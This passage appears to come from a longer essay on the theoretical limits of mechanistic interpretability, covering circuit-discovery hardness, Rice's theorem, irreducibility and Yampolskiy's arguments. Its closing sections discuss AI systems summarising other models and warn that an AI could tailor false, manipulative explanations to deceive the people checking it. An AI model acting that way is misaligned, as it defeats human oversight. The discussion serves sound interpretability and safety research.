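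Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. For that person to finish a description of a trillion-weight model in that time, the description could have at most about one word for every 450 weights. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* uses a stricter standard, arguing that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp, ideally within their short-term memory. But people understand many things that don't meet that standard. A mechanic can understand an engine without holding all of it in mind at once, because the parts make sense separately.

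### Most long strings have no short description

A simple piece of counting seems to make short descriptions unlikely. Suppose people write descriptions in some fixed language of 0s and 1s. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but the number of descriptions that are more than $k$ bits shorter is only

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{n-k-1} = 2^{n-k} - 1.$$

Each description picks out at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a description that saves more than $k$ bits. For $k = 20$ that is fewer than one in a million, however long the strings are.

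The theorem counts every string equally and requires a description to reproduce the string exactly. Neither assumption fits a trained network very well. Training favours some files of weights over others, just as writing a book favours readable text over the gibberish that makes up most strings of letters.

The adding network has an extremely short, exact description, consisting of its training program and the number that seeded its random starting weights. Anyone with these can repeat the training and get all 226,000 weights back, at least on the same hardware and software. But the description doesn't mention circles, and someone could study it for a long time without learning how the network adds. For a language model, the description would also have to include the training text, which is usually larger than the model.

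An explanation can also leave things out. People learned how the network adds even though the circle method doesn't closely fit 79 of its neurons. The parts of a large model that nobody can compress may be noise, or isolated facts such as phone numbers, which people can look up without a theory of them. The counting argument can't show whether the rest has a description people could read.

### Finding the smallest circuit

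Even if a short description exists, somebody has to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied how the computing time for this search grows with the size of the network. They considered simple layered networks with a yes-or-no output. They define a circuit as any subset of the neurons and the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network. Their basic question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most $u$ neurons.

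Trying every subset would take far too long, since a network of only 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ subsets, and a computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

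One of their proofs turns a familiar puzzle into a question about circuits. Suppose a party has 10 guests, 20 pairs of guests know each other, and someone wants to find four guests who all know one another. The proof shows how to build a network with $10 + 20 + 2 = 32$ neurons that has a sufficient circuit of $4 + 6 + 2 = 12$ neurons exactly when four such guests exist, since four guests make six pairs. A fast method for finding circuits would therefore also solve the party puzzle, which is known to be NP-hard.

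Settling for a slightly larger circuit doesn't help much. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. These proofs don't rule out an algorithm that always stays within some fixed multiple of the smallest size, such as twice.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) also analyses many other questions about circuits. A number of those are intractable too, but finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal and is easy to do. If a researcher deletes neurons one at a time until none are left, the network's output will normally change at some step. The circuit just before that step still works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. The researcher can find such a step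 among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range to search. However, the circuit may still contain thousands of neurons it doesn't need.

These theorems are the most direct challenge to the inference from access to recovery. Adolfi and colleagues quote several optimistic statements, including one Bau co-wrote, which says that experiments are easier on artificial networks than on brains because researchers can observe and disturb every part. They answer that being able to observe everything doesn't mean that questions about the network can be answered with little computation.

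This is logically correct, but the theorems cover worst-case networks, including ones that encode puzzles, and training may never produce networks like these. Deciding whether a three-neuron network can fit a given set of examples is also NP-hard, yet training works well because researchers don't need the best weights for every possible set. They don't need the smallest circuit either, and it might not teach them much. For example, a circuit that always answers yes is sufficient for any single input on which the whole network answers yes.

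Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, are more hopeful. They treat the search as an optimisation problem and call their method effective and scalable. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* likewise relies on plausible assumptions drawn from current models and sets aside exceptional cases where those assumptions might fail.

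That is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. Some researchers want both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees. *Interpretability requires interaction and integration of complexity-theoretic and experimental efforts* proposes using theorems and experiments together to find out when methods can meet people's needs.

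### Certifying what a program will do

Finding the smallest circuit is always possible given enough time, but there are questions about programs that no algorithm can answer in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and decide whether its behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs) has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

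The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program $Q$ and input $y$, whether $Q$ eventually stops on $y$. Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program is safe, and that a program that runs forever without producing anything doesn't count as safe. Given a safe program $G$, one can write a new program that runs $Q$ on $y$, discards the result, and then does whatever $G$ does. If $Q$ stops, the new program behaves like $G$ and is safe. If $Q$ never stops, the new program never produces anything, so it isn't safe. Testing the new program for safety would therefore decide whether $Q$ stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. If a program that produces nothing does count as safe, the same proof works with an unsafe $G$.

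Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument to claim that people can't contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, points out that the core of the argument was Rice's. According to the Substack essay *humility about the unknowable*, Rice's theorem also means that no amount of feature extraction or circuit tracing can guarantee a complete account of what a large network will do.

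However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to a single pass through a network. A pass has a fixed number of layers, so it always stops, and there are only finitely many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. An algorithm that tried them all would settle any question about the network's behaviour on such texts. No computer could finish running it, but the obstacle is the number of inputs, not undecidability.

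A language model that keeps writing text and reading it back is more like the programs in Rice's theorem, especially if its memory is unlimited. Real computers have limited memory, but Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that a limit remains because no algorithm can certify safe behaviour over the class of all finite hardware configurations. This result covers all finite machines at once, so it doesn't prevent people from proving something about the particular machine they have.

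The same is true of Rice's theorem. Programmers prove facts about particular programs, including two of those that checked the Riemann proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends building AI from a limited set of operations that people have already proved to be aligned with what they want. An arbitrary finished model is much harder to certify.

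A person can also understand a program without being able to answer every question about its behaviour. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that looks for positive whole numbers with $a^n + b^n = c^n$ and $n > 2$, and stops if it finds any. Anyone who can read code can see how it works, but proving that it never stops means proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

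### Charlesworth's theorem about comprehension

Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem is about what follows if someone understands a program very well. Let $S$ be a program that answers questions about whether other programs stop, though it may sometimes answer wrongly or not at all. Let $A$ be any person, machine or team. If $A$ can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of $S$'s answers, then by the theorem $A$ can also deduce that $S$ lacks $A$'s ability to answer such questions.

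The proof uses a program $S'$ that consults $S$ about itself and then does the opposite:

- If $S$ answers that $S'$ stops, $S'$ runs forever.
- If $S$ answers that $S'$ runs forever, $S'$ stops.
- If $S$ never answers, $S'$ waits forever.

So $S$ can't give the correct answer about $S'$. But if $A$ can prove whether $S$ makes a mistake about $S'$, and which one, then $A$ can work out what $S'$ does and so settle a question that $S$ can't.

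The theorem requires that $A$ be able to prove, for every program, whether $S$ answers wrongly about it. This is a strong requirement, but $A$ may make any number of mistakes on other subjects and doesn't have to think like a computer. This improves on older arguments that applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to human minds, because those assumed that people never contradict themselves.

The theorem's contrapositive does set a limit. If $S$ is at least as good as $A$ at these questions, then $A$ can't deduce all those facts about $S$. This would be true whether $S$ is a superhuman program or a perfect simulation of $A$. Charlesworth infers that nobody can fully understand themselves in this strict sense. The inference assumes, based on the views of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately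 simulates it. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) uses a different theorem to argue that either human thought isn't computation or people have a blind spot about their own thinking, or both.

The standard is far too high for a reader who wants to understand a real model. Someone might know how $S$ detects loops, which shortcuts it takes and where it usually goes wrong, and still be unable to judge its answer about every possible program. Most people would say this person understands $S$ rather well. The theorem doesn't rule out that kind of understanding, or the possibility of a grandmaster learning a concept from AlphaZero.

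### Whether people have to run a model to predict it

A network might also be computationally irreducible, meaning that no simpler program can replace its computations. By contrast, an astronomer can work out where the earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* traces the term "computationally irreducible" to Stephen Wolfram.

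In 2022 Peter Park argued that advanced AI would probably be irreducible in this way. Park claimed that the most efficient way to learn how such an agent will behave in a complex environment is to run it in that exact environment, and that data about its internals provides no shortcut. Park compared such agents to ecosystems, genomes and brains. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate a brain, with an announced budget of about $1.6 billion. Almost a thousand neuroscientists threatened to boycott it, and Park blamed irreducibility for its failure.

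Park thought coarse predictions were possible. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure obey a simple law. Park expected similar models of AI to be dependable but limited in scope, and doubted that researchers could use an AI's activations to find something as fine-grained as an intention to deceive.

Erik Jenner, who later worked on the study of look-ahead in Leela's network, replied that irreducibility doesn't rule out what people realistically want from interpretability. Jenner agreed that reading networks might prove too hard in the near future, but listed advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience. Researchers can easily read any weight, watch a network throughout its training, and train small versions on toy tasks. Another reader added that people predict each other quite well from their goals and habits, without simulating anyone's brain.

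The disagreement is partly about how much prediction is enough for understanding. Anyone can predict the adding network's answer in seconds by ordinary addition, without doing the network's 250,000 multiplications. Nobody has shown whether large language models have comparable shortcuts for most of what they do. Many probably have some behaviours that people can predict from a simple description and others that they can't.

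Irreducibility also limits prediction more than explanation. Park quotes ecologists who say that people can often analyse and explain a complex system's behaviour in hindsight, even though they couldn't have predicted it. So irreducibility is a smaller problem for the argument from computational transparency than for a safety plan that depends on knowing in advance what a model will do in a new setting.

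### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Roman Yampolskiy uses several of these results to draw a much stronger conclusion. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both definitions apply only to certain decisions, but he concludes that no explanation can be both accurate and understandable unless it is trivial.

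He gives the example of a mortgage system that weighs 100 facts about an applicant. If it lists all of them with their weights, the explanation is accurate but not very useful. If it lists only the two most important facts, he considers the explanation inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. Suppose the system approves any application with a total above zero. Income and repayment history together add 9 points, and the other 98 facts can subtract at most 0.05 each, or 4.9 in total. It is then exactly true that income and repayment history were enough, whatever else the application contained. The guarantees that Wu and colleagues proved for their card-shuffling networks rest on the same kind of bound. Some decisions will depend on a hundred small contributions with no such bound, but only a study of actual models could show how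 common such decisions are.

Yampolskiy also treats explanation as lossless compression and points out that some integers can't be compressed. But this doesn't show that any of a trained model's decisions corresponds to one of those integers.

Yampolskiy's argument from Gödel has a similar gap. He matches decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and since some true conjectures have no proof, he infers that some decisions have no explanation. But the arithmetic, written out in full, always proves that a given network produces a given output for a given input. There may be no proof that the decision was correct, but then the machine didn't have one either. Yampolskiy himself says that the matching may not preserve what the decisions are about.

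Elsewhere he argues that a human can't fully understand a mind with many more possible states than a human mind. But a mechanical counter with enough dials has more possible states than any brain, and a child can understand how it works.

He also proposes ranking algorithms by the minimum intelligence needed to understand them, and repeats the idea in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. There may be such concepts, but he gives no example. IQ compares individuals on short tests, so it is a poor guide to what a group could work out in ten years with computers and paper.

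His premises do support the weaker claim that people won't be able to take in the explanations of many decisions if those explanations have to be complete as well as accurate. A complete printout of Stockfish's search, for example, is already too long for anyone to take in.

### Building models that are easier to read

Developers could avoid some of these problems by changing the models. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that restricting a network's design might make questions about it tractable. An AI made only from proven parts, as Melo and colleagues recommend, would be an extreme case of such restrictions. Judging by Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1, a network doesn't always have to be smaller to be more readable.

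Requiring AI to be understandable can make it perform worse. Yampolskiy objects that an AI that makes only decisions it can explain will sometimes have to reject the best one. Park expected that software that people write in separate, understandable modules wouldn't match deep learning on many complex tasks.

A model restricted to existing human concepts may never acquire the new knowledge that people hoped to learn from it, just as King's drug-design program was limited to the vocabulary its designers supplied. It therefore seems safer to restrict how many parts of a network connect with one another than to restrict what those parts can represent.

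### Letting other AI systems do the reading

A computer that reads a billion weights a second needs less than 17 minutes to read a trillion. AI agents already experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, so the 31,700 years at the start of this section is not an obstacle for anyone willing to delegate the work. The hardness theorems still apply, because Adolfi and colleagues proved them for any method, whether people or machines carry it out. An AI may find better rules of thumb than people have, but unless P = NP, it can't have a fast method that always works.

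The AI eventually has to communicate what it found to a person. Charlesworth treats a person working with a computer as a different agent from the person alone, so if the two together can deduce something about a program, the Comprehensibility Theorem applies to the pair. This doesn't show that the person could have made the deduction alone, or can even understand it.

How much a person can check depends on what the AI reports. If it reports that 50 neurons are enough to produce the model's answer to one question, the person can switch off the rest and see whether the answer changes. This takes a single run, even if finding the neurons took a month. If it reports that the 50 neurons are enough for every input, there may be too many inputs to test, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs have $2^{100}$ combinations. A proof could establish the claim, and a computer could check the proof. But if the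 AI reports that the neurons represent the user's intentions, it isn't clear what would count as a proof, and people would have to rely on experiments whose results might also fit a rival description.

Most people learn physics from textbooks without repeating the experiments, and they still understand some physics. By the same standard, a person who can't check an AI's summary of a model still seems to understand something about the model, if the summary is true and they can use it to work out what the model will do in a new case. But other people did do the experiments in the textbook. If one superhuman system summarises another, perhaps nobody has checked the summary, and a false one could be just as convincing.

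Yampolskiy warns that people who get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation won't be able to tell when it starts giving wrong or manipulative ones. He adds that an AI could use what it knows about its listeners to make false explanations believable. He is therefore surprised by proposals to have AI systems present competing explanations to human users. Comparing the explanations could expose some mistakes, but only if the user can tell which one is better supported.

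Understanding may matter less where people can test the results directly. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) asks whether scientists need to understand how AI reaches its conclusions. A physicist can compare a prediction with an experiment without knowing where the prediction came from. But this kind of check isn't available to someone deciding whether a model will behave well in a situation nobody can safely test. If they can only repeat an AI's summary of the model, they are trusting the AI, even if the summary is true.
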